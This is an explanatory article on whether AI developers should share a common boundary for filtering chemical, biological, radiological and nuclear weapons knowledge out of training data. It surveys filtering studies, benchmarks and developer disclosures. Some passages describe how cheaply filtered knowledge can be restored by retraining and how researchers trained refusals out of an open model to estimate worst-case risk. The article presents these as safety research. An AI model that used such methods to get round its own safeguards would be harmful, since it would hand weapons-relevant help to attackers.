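# Whether frontier AI developers should share a common boundary of hazardous knowledge

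## What a boundary of hazardous knowledge is

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, some of which could help a person build a weapon. The concern is mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A boundary of hazardous knowledge is the line a developer draws between what it tries to keep out of a model and what it lets the model learn. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, each draw their own line, and people disagree about whether they should continue to do so. They could keep separate boundaries, adopt one common boundary, or agree on a common core, a minimum that all of them remove and to which each may add.

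### How knowledge gets into a model, and how developers keep it out

A language model is a network of simple processing units joined by adjustable connections, whose strengths engineers call weights or parameters. In pretraining, the first large stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and each error leads to a small correction of the weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The model learns virology the way it learns French grammar, from whatever documents contain it, and nobody selects the facts individually. The knowledge is spread across the weights, so engineers can't simply look it up and delete it. Post-training then shapes how the model uses what it has learned, including which requests it declines.

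Data filtering deletes documents or passages from the training data before training begins. The data contains hundreds of millions of documents, so developers have to sort it with software, using either keyword lists or classifiers, which are programs that label a text as hazardous or harmless. Unlearning adjusts the weights of a finished model to suppress a body of knowledge. This spares the developer a new training run, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that existing methods mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it, so a little further training restores it.

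Both methods have to deal with dual-use knowledge, which serves legitimate work as well as weapons development. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which several large US developers share safety practices, gives the example of pathogen research, which lets a model help with vaccines but could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Deleting all such material would severely limit a model's usefulness in medicine and science. The Forum also warns that a model may assemble a dangerous capability from documents that are harmless individually. Whoever draws the boundary therefore has to decide how much useful knowledge to give up for how much safety. Over-removal means deleting so much that legitimate users lose knowledge they need.

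### What a model learns, what it says and whom it serves

A model may not answer a technical question about a dangerous virus because it never learned the answer, because it was trained to refuse, or because the developer reserves such answers for vetted laboratories. The Frontier Model Forum treats these as separate kinds of safeguard (capability limitation, behavioural alignment and access control), and they fail in different ways. A model that refuses still contains the knowledge, so anyone who gets around the refusal can obtain it. Access rules work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, so the developer no longer controls access and users can remove the refusals. If a model lacks the knowledge, someone has to add it before the model can give the answer.

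Two methods from 2026 show that rules about speech and access can be used with or without a boundary around knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a model that keeps its hazardous knowledge and refuses by default, answering only when the operator's own software inserts a special marker. This model has rules about speech and access but no boundary around knowledge. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, instead steer virology, nuclear physics and other sensitive subjects into small add-on modules during training. The developer can switch a module off for the public and leave it on for a trusted customer. Across models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off gave nearly the same result as filtering the subject out of the training data. This method still requires a boundary around knowledge, because somebody has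 to decide which documents belong in the virology module.

### Five things developers could share

A "common boundary" could mean that developers share any of the following, from loosest to tightest: a list of topic categories, a written definition, a set of labelled examples or a test, a classifier, or a limit on how much hazardous knowledge a finished model may retain.

The differences are easier to see in an example from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which prints a Wikipedia article that its filter for hazardous biology deleted. The article is about the 2020 Conference USA men's basketball tournament, a college competition that the organisers called off after one day of play because of COVID-19.

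A boundary could be a list of topics that developers agree to remove, such as bioterrorism and enhanced pandemic pathogens. Those are two of the six biology headings in WMDP, a public multiple-choice test that specialists wrote as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. But a list of topics gives little guidance on particular documents. Two developers could sign the same list, and one might then delete every paper on influenza transmission while the other kept most of them.

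**A written definition** adds criteria, such as how technical a passage must be before it counts. Any person applying one would keep the basketball article, but developers use software to apply it. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a written "constitution" on CBRN content and had it flag documents. This was the best of their classifiers on artificial test documents, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But when they added it to the filter for real training data, the resulting model had slightly more hazardous knowledge than one trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones, and that harm is too nuanced to define through instructions alone.

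A shared boundary can be defined by labelled examples or by a test. Examples settle hard cases by precedent. O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 scientific papers labelled hazardous and 66,360 labelled harmless. They worried that a classifier trained only on journal papers would do poorly on other kinds of writing, so they added versions of the papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, along with roughly 75,000 web documents labelled by a larger language model. Whether such a classifier flags the basketball article depends on whether the harmless examples include enough non-technical writing that mentions a pandemic. A shared test lists questions that a finished model should be unable to answer, and leaves each developer to work out which documents to delete.

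The filter that removed the article sends any document containing at least two terms from a keyword list to a classifier, which scores it for hazard. O'Brien and colleagues name non-technical writing about COVID-19 as a common source of false alarms, and the filter also removed a news item about oil prices and the Omicron variant. Every developer who ran this filter at the same settings would remove the same two documents. But developers who share the classifier and choose different cut-offs can differ by more than a factor of two in how much they remove. The filter deleted 4.96% of the documents in the last phase of training with the cut-off at 0.0105, and 2.02% with the cut-off at 0.5.

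**The pass mark.** Developers could agree that no finished model may score more than, say, three points above guessing on a given test. This is the tightest arrangement because it governs the result, so a developer whose filter ran as agreed still fails if its model scores too high. But it again leaves developers free to keep or delete the basketball article, as long as the model scores low enough.

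The arguments for and against a common boundary depend on what developers would share. The fear that one mistake would spread to every model is a serious objection to a shared classifier, but hardly an objection to a shared list of topics. Doubts about whether experts could agree count more against a shared pass mark than against a list of six headings. Supporters who show that developers all name the same weapons have shown very little about whether those developers delete the same documents.

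### What filtering achieves

Two experiments from August 2025 found that filtering affects models' knowledge, though the size of the effect differed.

Chen and colleagues, at the developer Anthropic, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions from WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and filtering cut the model's margin over chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, code, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not drop significantly. The result is encouraging but modest, because the unfiltered model was barely better than guessing and so had little hazardous knowledge to remove. The team also did not test whether further training would restore the removed knowledge.

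O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (word fragments), some with hazardous material filtered out. The filtering took less than 1% of the total computing. On WMDP biology questions that a model could not guess from the options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones between 34% and 37%. In a harder format that hides the competing options, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. The filtering hardly changed general knowledge. The team then retrained the models on biology papers from the hazardous side of the line, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the filtered models resisted relearning the material far better than the alternatives. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

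When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model still used it well. That matters for any system connected to a search engine, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the passage gains little from having a model read it. They also see a use for this ability, since a developer could supply sensitive documents to trusted users only.

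Filtering so far seems to become more effective as models grow, which matters because frontier models are much larger than any in these experiments. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge because small models have too little weapons knowledge to measure. At the largest size, filtering whole documents reduced a model's medical knowledge to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Filtering individual tokens reduced it to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute, and did less damage to knowledge of related biology for the same loss of medical knowledge. A token filter could remove a phrase about the pandemic from a text about basketball and keep the rest. Roland and colleagues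 also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with scale, up to 5 billion parameters.

Classifiers used to filter training data make labelling errors. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the precision of the *Deep Ignorance* classifier at 44% when it catches 98% of hazardous documents, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. Missing hazardous documents may be worse than flagging harmless ones. In the paper's small experiment on keeping Spanish out of a bilingual model, filtering lost much of its effect once even a small share of the Spanish text slipped through.

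The main qualification is that filtering can be cheap to undo. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. Removing viral proteins from the data weakened the models specifically on viruses, and weakened larger models more, but retraining restored the lost performance for under $80 of computing. They estimate that undoing the filter of O'Brien and colleagues would cost less than $100, even with ten thousand training steps. This estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text, and O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining that text to be the real obstacle. The WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000 to produce, and a truly hazardous collection would be harder to assemble. This obstacle disappears for protein models because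 protein sequences are mostly public. For language models, filtering probably does more to stop a novice than a well-equipped group that can gather its own material.

Developers may be able to make filtered knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model against a portion of it at intervals during pretraining. At one billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge then took 20 times as much text as after filtering alone, though this was still only about two million tokens.

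Maiwald and colleagues offer a rare measurement of how the boundary's width affects a model. They compared nested exclusions, the narrowest covering only human-infecting viruses and the widest covering all viruses and closely related non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the widest exclusion removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest and reduced the model's performance on viral proteins by about 1.6 times as much, with almost no loss elsewhere. Prose is unlikely to separate as cleanly, because vaccine research and weapons-relevant research often appear on the same page. O'Brien and colleagues state that they did not address where the boundary should be and took the WMDP biology test as their target. Chen and colleagues also measured success with WMDP. Both experiments are therefore good evidence that a developer can enforce a boundary, but they provide no evidence that this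 boundary is in the right place.

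## How developers draw the boundary today and what they already share

Frontier developers publish a lot about which questions their models decline, but much less about what they remove from the training data. Several write only that they "filter" it, which could mean deleting duplicate web pages or weapons research. More is public about what they share. Several have used the same supplier of hazardous topics, many run the same tests, and the largest describe the danger in nearly the same words.

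### What developers disclose

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight models with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. OpenAI reports in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier proprietary model. It reused them even though, as it notes in the same document, open models carry different risks. A developer can carry such a filter over from one model to the next, and in principle could give it to another company.

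OpenAI also cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets by about half, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. This is cruder than filtering because it removes biology data without separating the hazardous part from the rest. To test the effect, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. They first trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not mask their capabilities. The two scored about the same on both general and biology tests, and the team concluded that halving the data had no substantial effect. They add that an attacker may therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. The comparison involves only two models, which may have differed in other ways, and it does not isolate the effect of the CBRN filters.

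OpenAI's wording is vaguer for its newer flagship model. In its passage on training data, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a data-processing pipeline that reduces personal information and serves other, unnamed purposes. The biology safeguards it describes at length are refusals, automated monitors, action against suspicious accounts, and an access programme for vetted laboratories. It also gives examples of the dual-use help that OpenAI restricts for ordinary users, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. A reader can form some idea of which answers OpenAI restricts, but not of which hazardous knowledge, if any, it keeps out of the training data.

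European law has not closed this gap. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure form under the EU's AI Act, describes the company's training text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". OpenAI lists keyword rules, matching against known files, and classifiers under the form's heading for removing illegal content. But a virology paper is legal to publish and read, so that heading covers little dual-use knowledge. OpenAI entered "N/A" in an optional box for other information about data processing. It may well still run its CBRN filters, but the form does not confirm this.

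Anthropic's wording is just as general. Anthropic (2026) states on its Transparency Hub, a set of public summaries of its models, that it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and it describes the filtering for Opus 5.5 in almost the same terms. "Classification" could mean a CBRN classifier like the one Chen and colleagues tested at the company in 2025, or software that separates good prose from bad. Their experiment is evidence that Anthropic knows how to filter for CBRN content, but not that it did so for the models it sells. Anthropic also treats all three models as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It therefore does not rely on filtering to make the models safe, and uses separate software to block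 requests for such help.

Anthropic has been much more open about that software. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the rules its biology classifier follows, consulted internal and external experts, and wrote detailed exemptions for benign uses. These rules cover both users' requests and the model's answers, and they can vary within one company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of a single model, with extra safeguards on Fable that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. For dual-use biology, at least, Anthropic seems to rely on controlling access. This doesn't show whether it also filtered a narrower set of weapons material out of the training data.

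In *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI* (April 2026), Meta describes protections for its Muse Spark model that begin with "filtering the data the model learns from". That phrase doesn't specify which subjects Meta filters or how much data it removes.

xAI and Amazon put the emphasis on what happens after training. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, contains no mention of a filter on training data. xAI tested the model before applying safeguards, and it scored 91% on the biology questions in WMDP, the public test of hazardous knowledge, against a human baseline of 61%. In response to its chemistry and biology results, the company added input filters, which screen users' requests for restricted knowledge.

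*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) lists refusals, content filters and continuous monitoring as the model's safeguards. It also describes a test in which an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, put 120 biology questions to the model. The model refused 17% of them, partly deflected another 18%, and answered the remaining 78 directly, including 44 that experts had marked as questions a model should definitely not answer. Nemesys nevertheless concluded that this ability was necessary but not sufficient to cross Amazon's threshold for biological weapons, and Amazon released the model. The test covered refusals, not training data, but a developer that relies on its own judgement for the details of a training-data filter could differ from specialists just as much.

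Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the newest account of an open-weight model, describes how the company prepared 23.8 trillion tokens of training text for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection removed duplicates, sexual content and several kinds of personal data, but left "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future filtering. For now it relies mainly on training the model to refuse. In Reflection's own tests, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones.

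Reflection justifies releasing Beam by rating its effect on biological and chemical weapons risk as "Limited", which means no material change relative to comparable open-weight models. Under that standard, each loosely filtered model that another developer releases makes the next one easier to justify.

The comparison group includes DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen, the main Chinese open-weight families. Test scores give some indication of what these models know, but little indication of how their developers treated the training data. In 2025 Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and found that at least one of the three scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests. The Chinese developers may have filtered their data in a similar way to OpenAI, or OpenAI's filters may have removed little of what those tests measure, in which case the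 other models could have matched gpt-oss without any filtering.

### What developers already share

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, has supplied several developers with material for drawing a boundary. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, report that SecureBio provided training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics for filtering pretraining data, which directly informed the design of "several frontier models". They do not name the developers. If each developer received the same list, several companies already share the loosest kind of common boundary, and a mistake in the list could affect all their models. But SecureBio may have tailored its lists, and a developer may have used only part of what it received. The claim also comes from SecureBio itself, which has an interest in showing that its work matters.

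Developers have adopted SecureBio's tests more widely than its lists. Mueller and Donoughe report that the tests are cited in model cards or risk frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. One test, BioTIER, comes close to setting a shared boundary for what models should answer, because SecureBio decides in advance which requests a model ought to refuse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9% of those requests and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, while its predecessor refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. Reflection ran BioTIER on Beam and a dozen other open models. Developers can use the test without agreeing with SecureBio about which requests to refuse. Astra may have answered some of those requests because its safeguards missed them, and others because OpenAI thinks a model should answer them.

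WMDP is the common yardstick for hazardous knowledge. It has 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, and Krishna and colleagues credit it to a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, consultancies and companies. Developers use it for different purposes. Amazon and xAI report their models' scores as a measure of risk, while Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used it to check whether a filter had worked. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss on the questions, among other material, to make it as dangerous as they could and estimate the worst an attacker might achieve. Developers have not agreed on a maximum score for any of these uses. Amazon's Nova Premier scored 84% on the biology questions and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 91%, and both companies released their models.

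The Frontier Model Forum gives developers a shared vocabulary. Its *Publications* page lists taxonomies of biological safety tests, a brief on thresholds, and work on nuclear security and on testing for CBRN risks in several languages. The most recent publication is from July 2026. No title on the list is about which documents a developer should delete from training data.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) records how many of the Forum's members mention each safeguard in their published safety frameworks. Every member's framework mentions training models to refuse and monitoring their inputs and outputs. Data filtering appears in at least one member's framework, but not all, and the same is true of unlearning, which the Forum labels experimental. A company can filter data without committing to it in a framework, so the practice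 may be more common than this count suggests. Still, as of mid-2025, not all members had publicly committed to having a boundary around knowledge, let alone a common one.

Developers agree much more closely about which capabilities should worry them. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) finds that six members' frameworks share one core idea, with slight variations: a model crosses the threshold when it helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat significantly more than other available resources would. The company must then investigate further or add safeguards. The table gives one threshold for each company as of May 2025, though some companies have others.

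| Developer | Who receives the help | How much help counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | "Material uplift", enough to produce and deploy a CBRN weapon reliably | Publicly available research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | "Significantly assist" with CBRN weapons | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | "Significantly assist", with a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties | Not given |
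| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Enough to carry out complex laboratory work consistently | Currently available research and tools |
| Microsoft | A low-skilled actor | "Significantly lowers the barriers" to a known CBRN threat | Not given |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |

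The small differences can matter. A model that offers more help than a person could find in 2021, but no more than the internet offered in 2023, might count under OpenAI's threshold but would not under Anthropic's. Words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" are a larger problem. The Forum acknowledges that they leave each developer to judge how much help is acceptable, which makes the companies' results hard to compare. It suggests that members might try to agree on what "significant" means.

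Even a precise threshold would not determine what to filter, because it describes what a finished model can help a person do. Google DeepMind, or any other company in the table, could stay below its threshold by removing a lot of virology from its training data, or it could remove nothing and respond to a crossed threshold with monitoring and restricted access.

### How far the boundaries differ

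The companies largely agree on which broad subjects are hazardous. All of them treat biological weapons as a serious hazard, and most treat chemical weapons the same way, but they differ on nuclear and radiological weapons. Amazon and Microsoft include these in their thresholds, whereas the corresponding category in OpenAI's framework covers only biological and chemical capability, and Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* likewise covers chemical and biological risks. Anthropic's threshold covered all four kinds of weapon in 2025, but the one it applied to its models in October 2026 covers only chemical and biological weapons. However, a company's thresholds don't reliably show what it removes from training data. OpenAI calls its training-data filters CBRN filters, so it appears to filter nuclear and radiological material even though its framework sets no threshold for either.

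Developers also differ in whether they filter for weapons knowledge at all. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss, but Reflection has postponed harm-specific filters for Beam. Both are open-weight models, for which filtering matters most. This difference is probably larger than any between two developers who both filter but define virology slightly differently.

Developers that do filter have published almost nothing that outsiders can compare. O'Brien and colleagues published their filter's cut-offs, deletion rates and mistakes, but OpenAI's description of the gpt-oss filters includes no such figures and doesn't define what the filters were meant to catch.

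Test scores are a poor substitute. Grok 4.20's result on WMDP makes it unlikely that xAI deleted most of the material behind those questions, but a large model may work out many answers from ordinary biology. A developer could also have removed the most dangerous production details without lowering the score much, because the WMDP questions leave them out. Low scores can mislead too. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, and Wallace and colleagues had to train the refusals away before they could measure its knowledge.

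Some of the secrecy is commercial. A researcher interviewed for Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) called the large companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, and attributed this to competition and copyright worries. Secrecy also has a safety purpose, because a detailed list of removal targets would point an attacker towards the knowledge that matters most. OpenAI withholds its biological threat scenarios from the public on similar grounds, but shows them to selected outside experts for comment. Developers could similarly let a trusted third party compare their filters. Nobody has publicly measured how much the filters differ, though both the claim that separate boundaries leave dangerous gaps and the claim that they protect against shared mistakes depend on it.

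## The case for one common boundary

Supporters of a common boundary object that outsiders can't compare developers' filters, that companies decide in private which knowledge counts as hazardous, and that each company has to pay to define its own boundary. These supporters include safety researchers, biosecurity specialists and legal scholars, and their proposals differ.

The simplest proposal came in an early forum post, *On excluding dangerous information from training*, which called on researchers to build one standard filtering tool for everyone who trains models. It also suggested training data as a good first target for AI regulation. Its author expected safety-minded companies to adopt such filters voluntarily, and less careful ones to follow once the tools made filtering easy.

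The idea now has much wider backing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) lists shared filters for weapons-relevant content as a priority for biological and chemical security. Over 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The paper's reasons are that filters are easy to share and that no developer benefits from having bioweapon protocols in its training data. The second reason is hard to dispute for weapons protocols, but developers do benefit from ordinary virology, so they are likely to disagree about whether to filter it.

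SecureBio, the nonprofit that already supplies developers with topic lists, makes a more detailed case in *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which calls for the field to converge on a "shared operational definition of dangerous biological content". The paper sorts biology into three tiers. Developers would remove the narrowest and most dangerous tier from training data, reserve a middle tier of dual-use methods for verified scientists, and let models answer everything else. Marshall and colleagues call their definition a minimum, so it supports a common core that developers could add to at least as well as it supports a single boundary for all developers.

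Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, come closest to proposing a single binding boundary. They want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, which would write rules for sorting newly produced pathogen data into five levels. Most biological data would fall into the lowest level and carry no restrictions. The rules would bind all scientists, whether or not the government funds them. But the proposal covers new laboratory data, used mainly by specialised biological models, and not the existing web text that chatbots learn from, so it supports a common boundary for chatbots only by analogy.

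### Comparing what developers removed

To check a developer's claim that its model lacks hazardous knowledge, an auditor needs a stated definition of that knowledge. If two developers use different definitions, the auditor cannot compare their claims or tell which developer has removed more.

Suppose developers A and B each report removing 95% of the hazardous documents in their training data, and an auditor runs both filters on the same sample. A's definition of "hazardous" covers 1,000 documents in the sample. B's narrower definition covers only 400 of those. Each filter removes 95% of the documents its developer defines as hazardous, and B's filter removes nothing else.

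| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents covered by its own definition | 1,000 | 400 |
| Documents removed | 950 | 380 |
| Share removed, by its own definition | 95% | 95% |
| Share removed, by A's definition | 95% | 38% |
| Documents left in, by A's definition | 50 | 620 |

Both reports are accurate, but B leaves in twelve times as many of these documents as A does. B isn't necessarily the worse developer, because the 600 disputed documents might be harmless virology papers, in which case A has deleted at least 550 papers that legitimate users may need. A common definition makes it clear that A and B disagree about these documents, but it doesn't settle which developer is right.

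An audit also has to count the harmless documents that a filter removes, since a developer could catch every hazardous document by deleting every document about biology. For safeguards on finished models, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* similarly recommends that developers report how often the safeguards block harmless requests, along with results on shared tests for each type of biological risk.

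Developers of biological models have already drawn different boundaries. As Bloomfield and colleagues describe, the developers of the protein model ESM3 left viral proteins out of its training data, while the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out only viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Both teams could say they had excluded viral data, but Evo 2's exclusion doesn't cover viruses that infect bacteria.

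Even researchers who publish their methods may withhold their definition of hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues published the instructions they gave a language model for labelling documents for their filter, but redacted the list of hazardous subjects. In the visible part, they instructed the model to label borderline texts as hazardous and to lean towards that label for technical text about COVID. A developer with the same list but the opposite rule for borderline texts would remove fewer documents. An auditor can check a secret definition only by seeing it in confidence. Ten developers with ten definitions would need ten such arrangements, and the auditor still couldn't compare the results.

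Auditors could compare finished models by giving them the same test, without knowing which documents each developer deleted. But whoever chose the questions would have defined what counts as hazardous, and the scores would be comparable because every model faced that same definition. Critics who raise this as an objection are therefore arguing for a shared test instead of a shared rule about documents.

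Test scores are also harder to interpret than they look. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI convened a group of evaluators from China, the EU, the UK and the US. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) sets out the group's plans and explains that a low score helps to rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to that capability and the evaluators drew out the model's best performance. Even setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score, and evaluators don't always report the setting.

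Evaluators who choose different subjects can also reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked non-experts to write attack plans, some with a model's help and some with only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The study covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon and confirmed that the model gave material help only for radiological ones. A study limited to chemical and biological weapons, as OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks are, would have reported no material help.

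Developers' reports seldom give enough detail to resolve such differences. In *STREAM*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological tests. According to Gupta and colleagues, no model report examined against that standard met it.

A common test can also expose gaps that a developer's own test would miss. Marshall and colleagues put the same 398 dangerous or dual-use requests to 52 models, which refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of them. On one theme in the most dangerous tier, most of the models answered every request, and even the four strictest answered many. A developer whose own definition omitted that theme would have had no reason to test for it. Repeating the test showed that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5% between May and July 2026, while GPT-5.5's fell by 15 points. These results don't show what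 any developer removed from its training data, because the test measured only refusals, but they illustrate what outsiders could learn from a common measure of removal.

Auditors can use a common definition without developers having to filter by it, which weakens the audit argument. In the example above, the auditor could publish the figures of 95% and 38% without B changing its boundary. B would then be under pressure to remove the 620 documents or explain why it kept them. Supporters could expect this pressure to make the boundaries converge, but B might have a good reason for keeping the documents. The argument therefore makes a strong case for using a common definition in audits, but a weaker one for a common boundary.

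### Who should decide what a model may know

Frontier models serve very large numbers of people who had no say in how developers trained the models. People affected by training decisions can reasonably expect developers to explain them, consult experts, and hear complaints. A company that decides privately which knowledge to remove from its models need not do any of this, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Supporters conclude that a boundary set openly with outside experts is easier to defend.

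The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, accepts much of this reasoning. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that developers can be open about how they set their thresholds, but that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable requires "inclusive public discourse" and input from many groups. The Forum was writing about how much risk to accept from a model, but deciding to delete virology papers involves the same kind of trade-off.

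Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the Pathogen Data Board proposal, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that there is "no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks". As a result, Pannu said, some frontier developers make their best guess and leave out viral data.

Filtering a model differs from many other decisions companies make about their products because users may never notice what is missing. A reader can look through a textbook, see what it leaves out and buy another. A commenter on *On excluding dangerous information from training* raised this problem for cybersecurity, warning that a model that had never learned about security would write insecure code and people in a hurry would use it anyway. The author replied that developers could keep knowledge of common vulnerabilities, which programmers need to write safe code, and remove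 knowledge of attack techniques, which most programmers don't need. Another participant found this convincing. The exchange produced a more precise line than the original post offered, and a formal process could do the same for harder subjects.

Bloomfield and colleagues base their design for such a process on the record of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which has overseen research for decades. Scientists have complained that NIH committees took months to decide who could see genetic data, and that some decisions seemed arbitrary. Appeals were difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues also think that an agency shouldn't police the research it pays for. They want clear rules that treat like cases alike, a neutral arbiter, guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal.

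Their own draft shows how hard it is to write clear rules. They criticise US policy as too vague for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. Yet they use the same phrase to define each restricted level, as data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. They describe the levels as preliminary and would leave the Board to specify the virus families, types of data and quantities.

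A stronger objection is that each company could consult outside experts about its own boundary, as Anthropic did for the rules of its biology classifier. Companies can give reasons and take expert advice without all reaching the same answer. Supporters can reply that a company is still deciding alone if it picks its own advisers and may overrule them. They can add that a scientist whose field disappears from several models would have to complain to each developer. Both replies favour an independent body, which would most naturally set one boundary, although it could approve several.

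A common process isn't necessarily open or independent, either. NTI admits participants to its working group by invitation and doesn't publish the membership list, so that evaluators can speak candidly. Several AI companies helped fund BioTIER's development, though Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no role in designing it. A common boundary set in private by a few insiders would be no easier to defend than a company's own, and it would affect more people.

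Full openness would help attackers, but BioTIER offers a compromise. It describes the three tiers and gives examples of what belongs in each, but it does not name the theme that most models failed to refuse, and the full benchmark is available only on request. The public could then debate which subjects to remove, while vetted experts settled the details.

### What small developers and researchers would gain

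Drawing a boundary requires specialists, and small developers can't afford many of them. Once the specialists have drawn it, other developers can copy it at almost no cost. If governments or large companies paid for the work once, small developers could filter to a standard they couldn't reach alone.

BioTIER gives some idea of the effort needed to define hazardous knowledge. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions, and every question went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. This work produced a test for one field, not a filter. O'Brien and colleagues found that running a filter can take few resources by comparison, so lack of expertise is probably the larger obstacle for many small developers. Reflection AI, which postponed harm-specific filters for its Beam model, might have used a ready-made one, though it may have had other reasons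 to wait.

Large developers have reasons to share a common boundary. The Frontier Model Forum warns that one company's safeguards may eventually become obsolete if others train equally capable models without safeguards, since people could use those models instead. Google's safety framework, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, describes the social value of certain safeguards as "significantly reduced if not broadly applied". Google adds that its adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. A common boundary would give such a company more assurance that its competitors were applying similar safeguards.

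A small developer could change the settings of a shared filter, but it would lack the expertise to know which changes are safe. A recommended default would therefore be more useful to it than a set of options.

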